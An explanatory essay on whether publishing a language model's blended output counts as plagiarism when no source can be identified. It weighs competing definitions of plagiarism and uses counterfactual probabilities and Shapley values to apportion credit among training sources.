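# Plagiarism when the sources of a text or program cannot be identified

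## What plagiarism is and how a language model reuses text

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words, ideas or work as one's own without due acknowledgement. Frye (2026), in *Aspirational Attribution*, credits the Roman poet Martial with coining the term and notes that ancient Greek philosophers accused one another of taking ideas. In the usual case, a student copies a page from a library book and hands it in as an essay, and a teacher who finds the book can compare the two.

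Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can make it hard to identify the sources of a text or program. They produce fluent prose and working code from patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing, usually without naming any of it. The person who publishes the result may be unable to point to a source, and so may someone who suspects plagiarism. Critics call such software a "plagiarism machine". In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), the Stanford law professors Lemley and Ouellette argue that the critics may be right, but in a different sense than they intend. They say that language models seldom copy anyone's creative expression, but that the ideas come from somewhere and the models are bad at identifying where.

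### Four kinds of plagiarism

Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, distinguishes four kinds of plagiarism by what the writer takes. In word-for-word plagiarism the writer copies a passage exactly. In paraphrasing plagiarism the writer changes some of the words but keeps the sequence, so that "the harvest failed and prices rose" becomes "the crops failed and costs went up". In secondary-source plagiarism the writer copies references from another work without reading the sources cited. A biologist who takes a citation of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* from a colleague's bibliography without opening the book takes credit for the colleague's reading. This is hard to detect, but one sign is a citation error repeated in a later paper. In idea plagiarism the writer takes an idea, method or argument without credit and puts it in new words. Martin mentions allegations that scientists reviewing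 a rival's unpublished paper stalled the review and rushed out their own paper on the same finding.

What counts as *due* acknowledgement varies with the setting. A playwright who uses "To be, or not to be" need not name Shakespeare, because the audience will recognise the line. An author who mentions evolution need not cite Darwin, because the idea is common knowledge, so widely shared that no one in particular is owed credit for it. People also accept that politicians deliver speeches written by their staff and that celebrities publish memoirs by ghostwriters. Martin calls this institutionalised plagiarism, as opposed to the competitive kind that universities punish, and points out that it fits the usual definitions although hardly anyone calls it plagiarism. On his account, then, which cases people condemn depends largely on the customs of their community, and not only on the literal definition.

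### Plagiarism and copyright infringement

People often use "plagiarism" and "copyright infringement" interchangeably, but they are different wrongs. Copyright infringement is a legal wrong. The infringer exercises one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as reproducing or distributing a work, without permission, and the holder can sue. Plagiarism is an ethical wrong, the failure to give credit. Charest (2020), in *Law and Ethics of Copying*, a guide for the organisation Authors Alliance, explains that community norms govern plagiarism and that its most likely consequences are professional or academic sanctions.

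Plagiarism and copyright infringement can each occur without the other. Auburn University's guidance gives the example of someone who posts one of Shakespeare's sonnets online under their own name. This is plagiarism but not copyright infringement, because the sonnet is long out of copyright. A website that offers pirated copies of a recent novel under the novelist's name infringes copyright but does not plagiarise, because it does not misrepresent who wrote the book.

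Copyright also protects only the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. This matters for language models, because the more thoroughly a writer rewords an argument, the less copyright law applies, while the complaint of idea plagiarism stays just as strong. In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Lemley and Ouellette distinguish copyright infringement and plagiarism from the harm of bad scholarly practice, such as failing to verify a claim or learn the relevant literature. People tend to conflate the three, but an author can be guilty of bad scholarly practice even when no one has a claim to credit.

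### Training a model and generating text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as numbers and outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. Developers write the function's general structure as code, but most of what the model can do depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* describes how developers turn these random weights into a working model.

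Developers of language models begin by gathering web pages that automated crawlers have copied, encyclopedias, academic papers, and books from licensed and sometimes pirate collections. The Pile, a dataset that several developers have used, draws on 22 smaller ones, including an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles. Before training, the developers filter and clean the text, which removes clutter such as "next" buttons and social media counters, and sometimes also the names of authors and copyright owners.

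Software next splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. During training, the model computes probabilities for the token at each position in a passage from the tokens before it. The training program then shifts the weights very slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. One of the Copyright Office's examples is a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training on that line raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Another example is a line by the children's author Lemony Snicket, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on it pushes the same weights some way towards "sights". The program repeats this process over an enormous number of passages. Training on both authors' lines has by then changed the same weights, which contain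 no record of which text caused which change.

Developers usually train a model further on smaller, carefully chosen sets of text, for instance to make it better at following instructions. This further training may be done by a different company. Perplexity and Nvidia each trained Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta had released, further for their own products. A finished model may therefore have been trained on text that several companies collected at different times.

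A model writes text using the same prediction step, with its weights held fixed. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model whose training data includes fairy tales. After "once upon a", it will probably rate "time" as the most likely next token. The program appends "time", feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats the process. The model is a function *f* that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate sampling rule *g* then picks one token. To produce *k* tokens, the program repeats these two steps *k* times, starting from the user's prompt. Most sampling rules involve some chance, so the same prompt can produce different text each time.

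The program does not consult any document from the training collection during this loop. It outputs an author's name or a reference for the same reason it outputs the rest of the sentence, which is that those tokens were probable. Simply asking it for sources is therefore a poor way to find out where a passage came from.

### Three routes from an earlier work to the output

An earlier work can reach a model's output in three ways. The user can supply it, for example by pasting an article into the conversation and asking for a summary. The surrounding software can fetch it by search. Or the model can draw on what its weights retain from training on the work, which engineers call parametric memory because weights are also called parameters.

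When a user asks the chatbot Claude which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys, Claude can generate a few search queries, which the system sends to a search engine. The system adds the full text of the top results, such as articles from CBS and *Billboard*, to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from this prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that it does not produce citations by itself; developers have to add a mechanism that links the answer to the retrieved documents.

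Still, when the text came from the user or from a search, the model had a particular document in its input, and anyone who saved that document can compare it with the output. The user may have pasted a passage with its author's name already removed, or the page that the search engine found may itself have copied from somewhere else, but someone looking for the original source can start from that document.

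Parametric memory offers no such starting point, because the model writes using only its weights, without access to the documents it was trained on. The developer may still hold the training files, but they don't show which documents contributed to a particular paragraph. Researchers have made limited progress on this problem. Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on generating text with traceable evidence, in a search that ended in February 2025. They counted 126 approaches that rely on outside documents and only 25 that deal with knowledge in the weights. Of those 25, 72% only evaluate how well existing models attribute their statements unaided. The review explains this neglect by technical difficulty and limited scalability.

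Some systems generate an answer first and then search for documents that support each claim. Readers can use these documents to check the claims, but a document may support a sentence without having contributed to it. The search therefore does not establish which works deserve credit, because a source, in the sense that matters here, is an earlier work that helped to produce the later one.

A model can also combine these routes. When it summarises three fetched articles, it still generates its wording, and often its framing, from its weights. An answer with citations can therefore contain an argument that appears in none of the cited pages.

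### Memorisation and blended output

Sometimes a model's weights retain a passage so well that the model can reproduce it. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They distinguish memorisation from regurgitation, in which the model generates such a copy, and from extraction, in which a user deliberately prompts it to do so. Memorisation happens during training, so a model can contain a memorised passage for years without ever generating it.

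Researchers cited by the Copyright Office tested Llama 3 on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Noam Chomsky invented the sentence as an example of good grammar without sense, so its meaning gives little help in predicting the next word. Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and each later word then had a probability above 90%. The model therefore had at least a one in seven chance of producing the full sentence from its first word alone.

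Models can also reproduce longer passages. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it showed that GPT-4, prompted with the opening of an article about New York's taxi trade, had continued it for hundreds of words with scattered differences, such as "yellow cabs" where the article had "signature yellow cabs". Anyone who published that output under their own name would commit word-for-word plagiarism, possibly without having read the article. How often this happens varies a great deal by model and by text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested do not memorise most books, though one, Llama 3.1 70B, could reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening words.

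Most output is not like this. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that models also generalise, combining patterns from many examples into something that matches none of them. Their example is a picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, which a user generated with an image model. No such picture existed before, so the image is not memorised in their sense, but it is clearly not independent of *Star Wars*. The patterns that training leaves in the weights range from very specific, like the Chomsky sentence, to very abstract, like the shape of a fairy tale. Blended output is text that draws on many of these patterns at once, with no visible mark of which part came from which work.

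Training a language model stores weights, and in ordinary generation the model does not pick out a passage and rephrase it. Martin's account is therefore misleading when he writes that the databases of language models contain complete texts and that developers have programmed most models to reword them. Some developers do use filters to catch copied text before the user sees it, but these act on the finished output. Martin is more reliable about the result, which is that models mostly avoid copying word for word and far more often mix ideas from various authors without crediting them.

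Suppose a graduate student in history asks a chatbot, with web search turned off, why so many towns let their walls fall into ruin. The chatbot returns a paragraph attributing this to the cost of keeping up with artillery. She changes a word or two and prints the paragraph in an article under her own name. A search for the wording finds nothing. The argument may be the central thesis of one historian whose book was in the training data, a point that forty textbooks share, or a combination of ideas that nobody had put together before. Neither the student nor her editor can tell which. A programmer who asks for a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings, and then publishes it as their own, is in the same position.

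Frye observes that students and scholars who use these tools often don't know the original source of what they submit, or even that there is one. Disclosing the use of AI would inform readers about the tool, but Lemley and Ouellette object that it would still give no credit to the people whose ideas the tool drew on. Have the student and the programmer plagiarised anyone, and what evidence could settle the question?

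## Whether plagiarism requires an identifiable source

The student who published a chatbot's paragraph about town walls might argue that she did not plagiarise, because plagiarism means taking someone else's work and nobody can tell whose work she took. Whether this defence succeeds depends on the definition of plagiarism, and published definitions differ on whether the source must be identifiable.

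### Fishman's definition

The definition most useful to her comes from Teddi Fishman, an American specialist in academic integrity. Fishman (2009), in *“We know it when we see it” is not good enough*, criticised the habit of describing plagiarism as theft, fraud or copyright infringement. A thief deprives the owner of something, whereas an author whose essay a student copies still has the essay. Fraud in law requires a loss to the victim, and a university that gives an undeserved grade seldom loses money by it. Fishman proposed instead to list the elements of plagiarism, as criminal law does for an offence. On her definition, plagiarism occurs when someone

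1. uses words, ideas or other products of work
2. that are "attributable to another identifiable person or source",
3. without crediting the source they came from,
4. in a situation where people legitimately expect original authorship,
5. in order to gain something, such as credit, which need not be money.

Fishman explains what several of these elements are meant to exclude. The third separates plagiarism from formatting errors, and the fourth excludes a politician who reads out a speechwriter's text. The requirement of an identifiable person or source distinguishes attributable information from common knowledge, so a student who writes that the Earth goes round the Sun does not need to cite a source.

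Fishman gives no other reason for the identifiable-source clause, and her account of the harm does not call for a stricter clause. She argues that plagiarism is harmful because the student asks for recognition for work without having had the benefit of doing it. Nobody has to show that a third party suffered. Her examples are papers that students get from friends, from the files that fraternities keep, or from paper mills, businesses that sell essays. The author of such a paper has agreed to let the student take it, and Fishman still calls using it without citation plagiarism. The buyer of a paper-mill essay may have no idea who wrote it, and it would be odd if that ignorance counted in the buyer's favour.

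### Definitions without the clause

*Plagiarism in research* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2014) defines plagiarism as using "someone else's intellectual product", such as a text, an idea or a result, and thereby implying that it is one's own. Helgesson and Eriksson left out three terms found in the usual definitions. They dropped "stealing" because a researcher can plagiarise a text that a colleague willingly handed over, and "passing off" because it suggests an intention to deceive, which they think plagiarism doesn't require. They also dropped "work" in the sense of labour, because a man who copies the design of a friend's handmade chair and says the design is his own has plagiarised the design, even though he did the carpentry himself.

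This definition requires that the plagiarist used someone else's text, but not that anyone can identify the source. Helgesson and Eriksson note, when distinguishing plagiarism from copyright infringement, that a person can pass off "a text of unknown origin from the dim and distant past" as their own.

The US government's rule for research funded by its Public Health Service also lacks the clause. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Plagiarism* (2024) defines plagiarism as appropriating "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without properly crediting them. The definition covers copying sentences and paragraphs, exactly or almost exactly, in a way that materially misleads readers about what the author contributed. It excludes limited reuse of stock phrases that describe a common method, self-plagiarism, and disputes over credit between former collaborators. It applies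 to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026.

When commenters asked the Office of Research Integrity (2025), the agency that oversees these cases, to define self-plagiarism, it replied that the definition of plagiarism already requires the material to be another person's rather than one's own. On this explanation, the phrase "another person's" separates other people's work from the author's. Someone else must have produced the material, but the definition does not require that anyone know who.

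### The argument that there is no plagiarism without an identifiable source

Some universities and commentators come close to the student's defence. In Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, undisclosed use of AI to write research text is unacceptable but "in most cases does not meet the definition of plagiarism", which the guidelines take almost word for word from the federal rule. eCampus News' *Stop calling every misuse of AI plagiarism* (2026) takes a similar view, that AI-generated content may be unauthorised or deceptive without automatically being plagiarism. Neither spells out an argument, but the strongest one available to the student has three premises:

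1. A person plagiarises only by presenting someone else's work as their own.
2. Work is someone else's only if it has an identifiable source.
3. Blended output has no identifiable source.

It follows that a person who publishes blended output under their own name does not plagiarise.

One reply is that the paragraph does have an identifiable source, the chatbot. *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, starts with the Association for Computing Machinery's definition, which covers misrepresenting "another's writings or other creative work" as one's own. It proposes extending this to the work of another human or machine, so that a scientist who got an idea from ChatGPT would cite ChatGPT and the date. Fishman's wording may not need the amendment, because it refers to a "person or source" and the student got her paragraph from somewhere.

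This reply is enough to show that the student hid where she got her text. But a footnote to ChatGPT would not credit the historian whose thesis the paragraph may contain. Whether she plagiarized earlier works like that one is a harder question, and the answer depends on what "identifiable" means.

### Three meanings of "identifiable"

Plagiarism doesn't require the user to know the source. If it did, a student who copied a photocopied chapter with the title page missing would be innocent, and anyone could avoid plagiarism by throwing the title page away before learning what it said. In Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine, warns that people who don't check a chatbot's output may not be aware that it has plagiarised. The warning makes sense only if there can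 be plagiarism from a source the user has never heard of. Helgesson and Eriksson separate the definition of plagiarism from the question of whether ignorance excuses the user. They hold that people who reproduce something they have read and forgotten may have some excuse, but have still plagiarised.

A more plausible reading is that a source is identifiable if somebody could find it. This is practical, since a university can hardly punish a student for copying from a work that no one can produce. Under the US rule, a finding of misconduct requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct is more likely than not. But on this reading, whether a text is plagiarised would depend on the search tools available. A paragraph that was not plagiarism in 2024 could become plagiarism in 2026 because someone had built a better index, and could stop being plagiarism if the last copy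 of the source was destroyed.

Helgesson and Eriksson distinguish what plagiarism is from how investigators decide whether it happened. Investigators without direct proof have to rely on probabilities, and the longer and more unusual a matching passage is, the more likely it is that the writer copied it. But a writer who copies a fairly ordinary sentence has still plagiarised, even if the investigator clears them for lack of evidence. The lack of a findable source is a good reason not to convict someone, but it does not show that they did nothing wrong.

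On the remaining reading, a source is identifiable if the material came from some particular person or work, known or unknown. This reading fits Fishman's stated purpose best, because common knowledge has no particular owner. It also makes her definition consistent with the other two, which require the material to be someone else's.

The student's argument fails because it uses "identifiable" in two senses. The premise that work is someone else's only if it has an identifiable source is plausible only if "identifiable" means "existing". She can support the premise that blended output has no identifiable source only if "identifiable" means "found so far". She has searched for the wording and found nothing, but that doesn't tell her whether a source exists.

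A failed search is weak evidence that a text has no source. Helgesson and Eriksson note that plagiarism software compares wording, so it cannot detect borrowed ideas or an English text translated into German. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, the Office of Research Integrity's August 2026 guidance on generative AI warns that plagiarism software may be poor at finding plagiarised material in AI-generated text. Human readers can find sources that the software misses. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the earlier work behind AI-written research proposals. The experts found uncredited sources for a considerable fraction of the proposals, which had got past plagiarism detectors.

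The same guidance does not change the federal definition of plagiarism. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarizes the guidance for staff, researchers should determine whether the text or ideas they take from AI were copied from another person's work, and cite the original if so. The agency thus recognizes that a chatbot's paragraph may contain another person's work.

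### Common knowledge and untraced sources

The common-knowledge exception could revive the student's defence. Copy, Shake, and Paste's *A good definition of plagiarism* (2013), a blog post that recommends Fishman's definition, describes common knowledge as "something that is not attributable to another identifiable person or source". If this is the whole definition of common knowledge, and "identifiable" means "found so far", then every untraced idea is common knowledge, including one that a single historian published in an obscure work in 1962.

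Common knowledge has no obvious owner because so many people have it, while an untraced idea may have exactly one originator, whom nobody has found. Helgesson and Eriksson's explanation of the exception for common knowledge preserves this distinction. In their account, some sentences, such as "Open the door", are so ordinary that it makes no sense to ascribe them to anyone, and a writer who copies and pastes one has not plagiarised. They cite the phrase "smokers with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", which had more than 58,000 hits on Google. But a writer could plagiarise a single word if someone had coined it to name a new concept. And if a writer copies enough ordinary sentences in the same order, the passage may belong to a particular author even though none of the sentences does.

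A search can distinguish a phrase that is common property from one whose source is untraced, because the common phrase turns up thousands of times and the untraced one not at all. This is harder with ideas. If a chatbot has reworded them, searching for its wording finds nothing, whether the idea is a point that forty textbooks share or a thesis from one forgotten book. Only someone who knows the literature is likely to be able to tell the two apart.

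Frye calls AI models machines for reproducing conventional wisdom, and suggests we assume that any idea a model produces is conventional wisdom, which nobody owns. This is a sensible first guess about much of what chatbots write, since ideas that recur throughout the training data have many more chances to shape the weights. But models can also reproduce long passages from particular newspaper articles and novels, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts found particular papers behind proposals that looked new.

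*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) starts from the same ignorance but addresses the opposite mistake. It predicts that many authors, unable to tell a synthesis from a paraphrase of one source, will conclude that their conversation with the model produced something new. An author who adopted Frye's assumption would also omit the citation, but for a different reason. Neither belief has much support until someone who knows the subject has checked.

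### The argument that all output is plagiarism

Other critics think the student is guilty whatever her search turned up. Plagiarism Today's *Is Plagiarism a Feature of AI?* reports that the eastern branch of the Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters, stated in 2023 that "plagiarism is a feature of the AI process", and that Noam Chomsky described ChatGPT as "basically high-tech plagiarism". Startari (2026) develops this idea into a theory in *Plagiarism Ex Machina*. He argues that a traditional plagiarist hides a source, which a reader can uncover by comparing texts, whereas a language model dissolves its sources, so comparison finds nothing even though the output still depends on earlier people's labour. He calls this structural appropriation.

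The argument is that using other people's work without credit is plagiarism, and that everything a model writes is therefore plagiarism, because it all comes from other people's work and the model does not credit them.

But if depending on others without crediting them is enough for plagiarism, then nearly everyone who writes is a plagiarist, including scientists. Martin, who thinks that language models commonly plagiarise, supplies much of the evidence. Children learn to speak and count from others, and nobody expects them to credit the inventors of language and arithmetic. Adults often hear an idea, forget where, and come to think it was their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Even scientists, who care a great deal about credit, cite little of what shapes their work. Martin cites studies from the 1980s which found that citations capture only a small fraction of the influence on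 a scientific paper.

*The Robots are Here* (2023), a report on AI in computing education, argues that using generative AI's output does not plagiarise the original authors. It reasons that human writers also read existing work and use it to write something new, and that generative AI does much the same. This comparison can show that output is not plagiarism merely because it was learned from others, but it cannot show that output is never plagiarism. A person who writes out a page of a novel from memory and signs it has plagiarised the novelist.

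Martin, who defends the sweeping charge, replies that people think with concepts and seldom draw directly on someone else's text, whereas models rewrite and mix texts and only seem to think. Whether models only seem to think is disputed, and the credit owed does not seem to depend on the answer. A scholar who thoroughly understands a colleague's argument and restates it without a citation has still committed idea plagiarism. Martin also grants that modifying other people's ideas enough is a form of creation.

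*Plagiarism Today* offers a better reply. It concedes that all new work builds on old work, but argues that the real issue is attribution, for which human writers have standards and AI systems had none. In its example, Google's chatbot Bard was asked which of two processors was faster. Bard took its answer from an article on the website Tom's Hardware, used similar language, and even wrote "we" as though it had run the tests. A human journalist who did that would be guilty of plagiarism. Chatbots that search the web now often link to the pages they use, so the complaint is out of date for some systems, but it still holds for text that comes from the weights. However, this reply does not support the claim that *all* output is plagiarism. It applies only where a human writer would have needed to cite someone, which excludes sentences like "Open the door".

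Startari would reply that the wrong lies in the system that turned millions of people's writing into a commercial product, not in the individual sentence. That may be a fair complaint against the companies, but it applies equally to a chatbot's multiplication table and to its uncredited version of a historian's thesis, so an editor cannot use it to decide which of them needs a footnote.

### Four test cases

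Four cases show where the definitions and arguments give different results. In the first, a student finds an unsigned notebook in a second-hand shop and hands in an essay copied from it. In the second, a student assembles an essay from pieces of twenty published articles without citing any of them, though he knows them all. In the third, a writer uses a sentence that thousands of people have written before. In the fourth, a mathematician proves a theorem and later learns that someone else had proved it in a 1931 paper that neither she nor anyone she learned from had read. The table shows whether each counts as plagiarism, taking Fishman's "identifiable" to mean "existing".

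| Case | Fishman | Helgesson and Eriksson | US research rule | No plagiarism without an identified source | All uncredited dependence is plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Twenty known articles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No defence | Yes |
| Common sentence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independent rediscovery | No | No | No | No defence | Yes |

The student with the notebook committed plagiarism under all three definitions. He used an essay that someone else wrote and implied that it was his, when he could easily have written that he copied it from an unsigned notebook. Only a definition that requires a named author would exclude his case, even though he did no more work than he would have if the notebook had been signed.

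The student with twenty articles has many sources, which is different from having none. An editor who compared his essay with one article at a time might find an overlap of only 5%, but each borrowed piece still has an author. Helgesson and Eriksson warn against relying on such percentages. They think a third of a page copied into a four-page paper, an overlap of just over 8%, would usually be a convincing case of plagiarism. The definitions would exempt only commonplace pieces, such as "The questionnaire was distributed to a random selection of...".

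Fishman requires an identifiable source so that using a common sentence doesn't count as plagiarism. Helgesson and Eriksson agree, because nobody can claim such a sentence as their intellectual product. The federal rule explicitly exempts stock phrases only where they describe common methods, but a writer who uses another everyday sentence hardly appropriates anyone's words or misleads readers about what he contributed. He plagiarizes only under the sweeping argument, because he did learn the sentence from other people.

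The mathematician is innocent on all three definitions, because she did not use the earlier proof. Helgesson and Eriksson say explicitly that if two authors independently write the same non-trivial sentence there is no plagiarism, however suspicious it looks to an investigator. Under the federal rule, she has appropriated nothing. Fishman's definition needs more careful reading, since the theorem is certainly attributable to another identifiable person. What saves the mathematician is the next element, which concerns the source from which the writer obtained the work, and she obtained the theorem by proving it. (Once she knows about the 1931 paper, she should of course cite it.)

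The student's argument does not help the mathematician, because the 1931 author is identifiable. So an identified source is neither necessary for plagiarism, as the notebook case shows, nor sufficient for it. Plagiarism depends on whether the later work came from the earlier one.

Independent rediscovery is harder for a chatbot user to claim. Even if the student who published the paragraph on town walls never opened the historian's book, the chatbot's developer may have trained the model on it. But finding the book in the training data would not show that it contributed to her paragraph, since the model might have produced the same argument from the forty textbooks alone.

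## Depending on many sources and sharing credit among them

To tell whether the student's paragraph on town walls came from the historian's book, her editor would need to know what the model would have written without the book.

An output depends on a source if, without that source, it would not have appeared or would have been less likely to appear. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence. If someone copies a page from a library book, the copy would not have existed without the book. A language model generates text partly by chance and has usually trained on related material, so in most cases the question is how much less likely its output would have been without a given source.

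"Without that source" can mean that the developer left the book out of the training data, or that the historian never wrote it. If the textbooks took the thesis from the book, deleting the book from the training data might change nothing, since the model would still learn the thesis from the textbooks. But if the historian had never written the book, the textbooks wouldn't contain the thesis either. Experiments on training data can only show the effect of deleting the file. Scholarly custom is closer to the second meaning, at least for distinctive ideas, since a careful author who finds the thesis in a textbook traces it back and cites the historian.

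### From the Bible to an obscure article

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, describe a spectrum of how much a source influences a model's output. At one end is a text like the Bible, which occurs so often in the training data that a model is likely to reproduce it word for word. In the middle is a paper they call Jones (2005), which is well known in a small field. An output that reflects its main ideas probably owes something to it, though the model is unlikely to repeat its wording and chance still plays a part. At the other end is an obscure article, Smith (1975). A model that has learned a lot about the subject might have arrived at Smith's idea by coincidence, even if Smith had never written the article.

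Earp and colleagues infer that the wrong done to Jones is more direct than any wrong done to Smith. Their spectrum is a plausible conjecture about how models behave, but they don't quantify it. It also relies on fame as a guide to influence, and fame can be misleading. An obscure dissertation may defend a thesis so odd that nothing else in the training data would lead a model to it. If that thesis turns up in an output, the dissertation is almost certainly the source. A famous paper may make a point that a model would have reached without it. An output depends on a source to the extent that the source made the output more likely.

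### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model 1,000 times with the historian's book in the training data and 1,000 times without it, then asks each trained model the student's question about town walls. This would be too expensive to do with a large model. The artillery thesis appears in 900 of the 1,000 answers from models trained with the book and 100 of the 1,000 from models trained without it. It still appears in those 100 because the rest of the training data sometimes leads the model to the same conclusion.

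So of the 900 answers that contain the thesis, about 100 would have contained it anyway. The other 800 are due to the book, and 800 out of 900 is about 89%. In general, if the idea appears with probability *p* when the source is in the training data and *q* when it is not, the proportion of appearances due to the source is

(*p* − *q*) / *p*.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use this formula to estimate the "probability of necessity", which is the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists consider the same probability when they ask whether a particular exposure caused a patient's illness.

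If the source were an obscure article instead of the book, the thesis might appear in 120 of 1,000 answers from a model trained on the article and in 100 of 1,000 from a model trained without it. Only 20 of the 120 appearances, about 17%, would then be due to the article. If the student's paragraph contains the thesis, coincidence is the more likely explanation by five to one, even though the article was in the training data and makes the same argument.

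"Coincidence" here means only that the model didn't need this particular article. The thesis may still have come from other works whose authors deserve credit. The 17% is the probability that the paragraph depended on the article, not the share of credit the student owes its author.

### The assumption behind the figures

These figures assume that adding a source never prevents the idea from appearing. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". The result for the obscure article depends heavily on it.

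To see why, imagine that each run with the article has a twin without it, identical in every other respect, down to the random numbers. If the article sometimes steers the model away from the thesis, some of the 100 runs that produced the thesis without the article may have twins that failed to produce it with the article. In the extreme case all 100 do, and all 120 appearances are due to the article. Tian and Pearl show that without the assumption the formula gives only a lower bound. The true figure would lie between 89% and 100% for the historian's book, which hardly changes the verdict, and between 17% and 100% for the obscure article, which is almost no information.

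The assumption is probably not strictly true of language models. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) further trained a small model on different combinations of five collections of text. Adding records of the European Parliament made the model, on average, less likely to generate a given biomedical abstract.

Even an irrelevant document can change the outcome of a single run, because a small change early in training can lead to different weights at the end. Suppose adding a cake recipe leaves the chance of the thesis at 10% but completely reshuffles which runs produce it. Then 90% of the runs that produced the thesis with the recipe would not have produced it without the recipe. Taken literally, counterfactual dependence would make the recipe a source of most paragraphs on town walls. The no-prevention assumption rules this out,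 because it implies that a document that doesn't raise the chance of the idea has contributed nothing. I would therefore treat the assumption less as a fact about training than as a decision to count only the sources that make the idea more likely.

Averages can also hide a source's influence. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give a numerical example that also applies to sources. Suppose half of all users ask about warfare and half about trade. On warfare questions, the book raises the chance of the thesis from 10% to 40%. On trade questions, it lowers the chance from 80% to 10%. Overall, 25% of answers contain the thesis with the book and 45% without it, so the book seems to make the thesis less likely. But in every 100 answers with the book, 20 are warfare answers that contain the thesis, and at least 15 of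 those are due to the book, which is at least 60% of the 25 answers that contain the thesis. The comparison should therefore use the question the student asked, not an average over everything people ask.

### When any one of several documents is enough

Suppose next that three documents in the training data contain the thesis: the historian's book, textbook A and textbook B. The thesis has a 90% chance of appearing if the training data includes at least one of them, and a 10% chance if it includes none. If the developer removes any one of the three, the chance stays at 90%, because the other two remain. If the developer removes all three, the chance falls by 80 percentage points.

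The usual way to test a source's influence, called the leave-one-out test, is to remove the source and see what changes. Here each of the three documents scores zero, although together they account for most appearances of the thesis. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that if two copyright owners contribute nearly identical data, removing either one's data changes almost nothing, so a royalty scheme based on the test would pay neither. This problem will come up often because duplicates are common in training data. It affects the Bible most, since thousands of documents quote it and removing any one of them would make no difference.

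The test can also assign too much credit. Suppose the thesis appears only if the model has trained on both a study of siege guns and a study of town accounts. Removing either study causes an 80-point drop, so the test assigns 160 points of credit in total when there are only 80 to share.

### The Shapley value

Economists have a standard method for dividing a joint gain, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The Shapley value of a source is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which one could add the sources. Let *v*(*S*) be the number of points by which a set of sources *S* raises the chance of the idea. For *n* sources, the share of source *i* is

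φ(*i*) = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*v*(*B* with *i* added) − *v*(*B*)],

where *B* is the set of sources that come before *i* in the order. In the example, *v* is 0 for the empty set and 80 for any set that contains at least one of the three documents. There are 3! = 6 orders:

| Order of adding | Book adds | Textbook A adds | Textbook B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, A, B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
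| Book, B, A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| A, Book, B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| A, B, Book | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| B, Book, A | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B, A, Book | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Average | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

Whichever document comes first adds all 80 points, and the others add nothing. Each document comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is 160 / 6, or about 26.7 points. With *n* interchangeable documents, each share is 80 / *n*, or 0.08 points for a thousand documents. For the studies of siege guns and town accounts, whichever comes second adds the 80 points, so each gets 40.

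Shapley's method is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Sources that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares. A source that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing. If the total is the sum of two separate gains, each source's share is the sum of its shares of those gains. People who design payment schemes like the method because it meets these conditions.

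However, a Shapley share does not measure dependence. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) illustrates this with two AI models that always give identical responses. Each receives half the credit, although each is redundant given the other. Similarly, the book's 26.7 points are its share of the 80 points that the three documents added together. When both textbooks were already present, including the book did not raise the chance of the thesis.

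### What counts as one source, and who came first

The shares also depend on how one counts sources. If the publisher of textbook A puts a second edition on the web, there are four documents with 20 points each. Textbook A then has 40 points and the historian's share falls from 26.7 to 20, although nobody has contributed a new idea.

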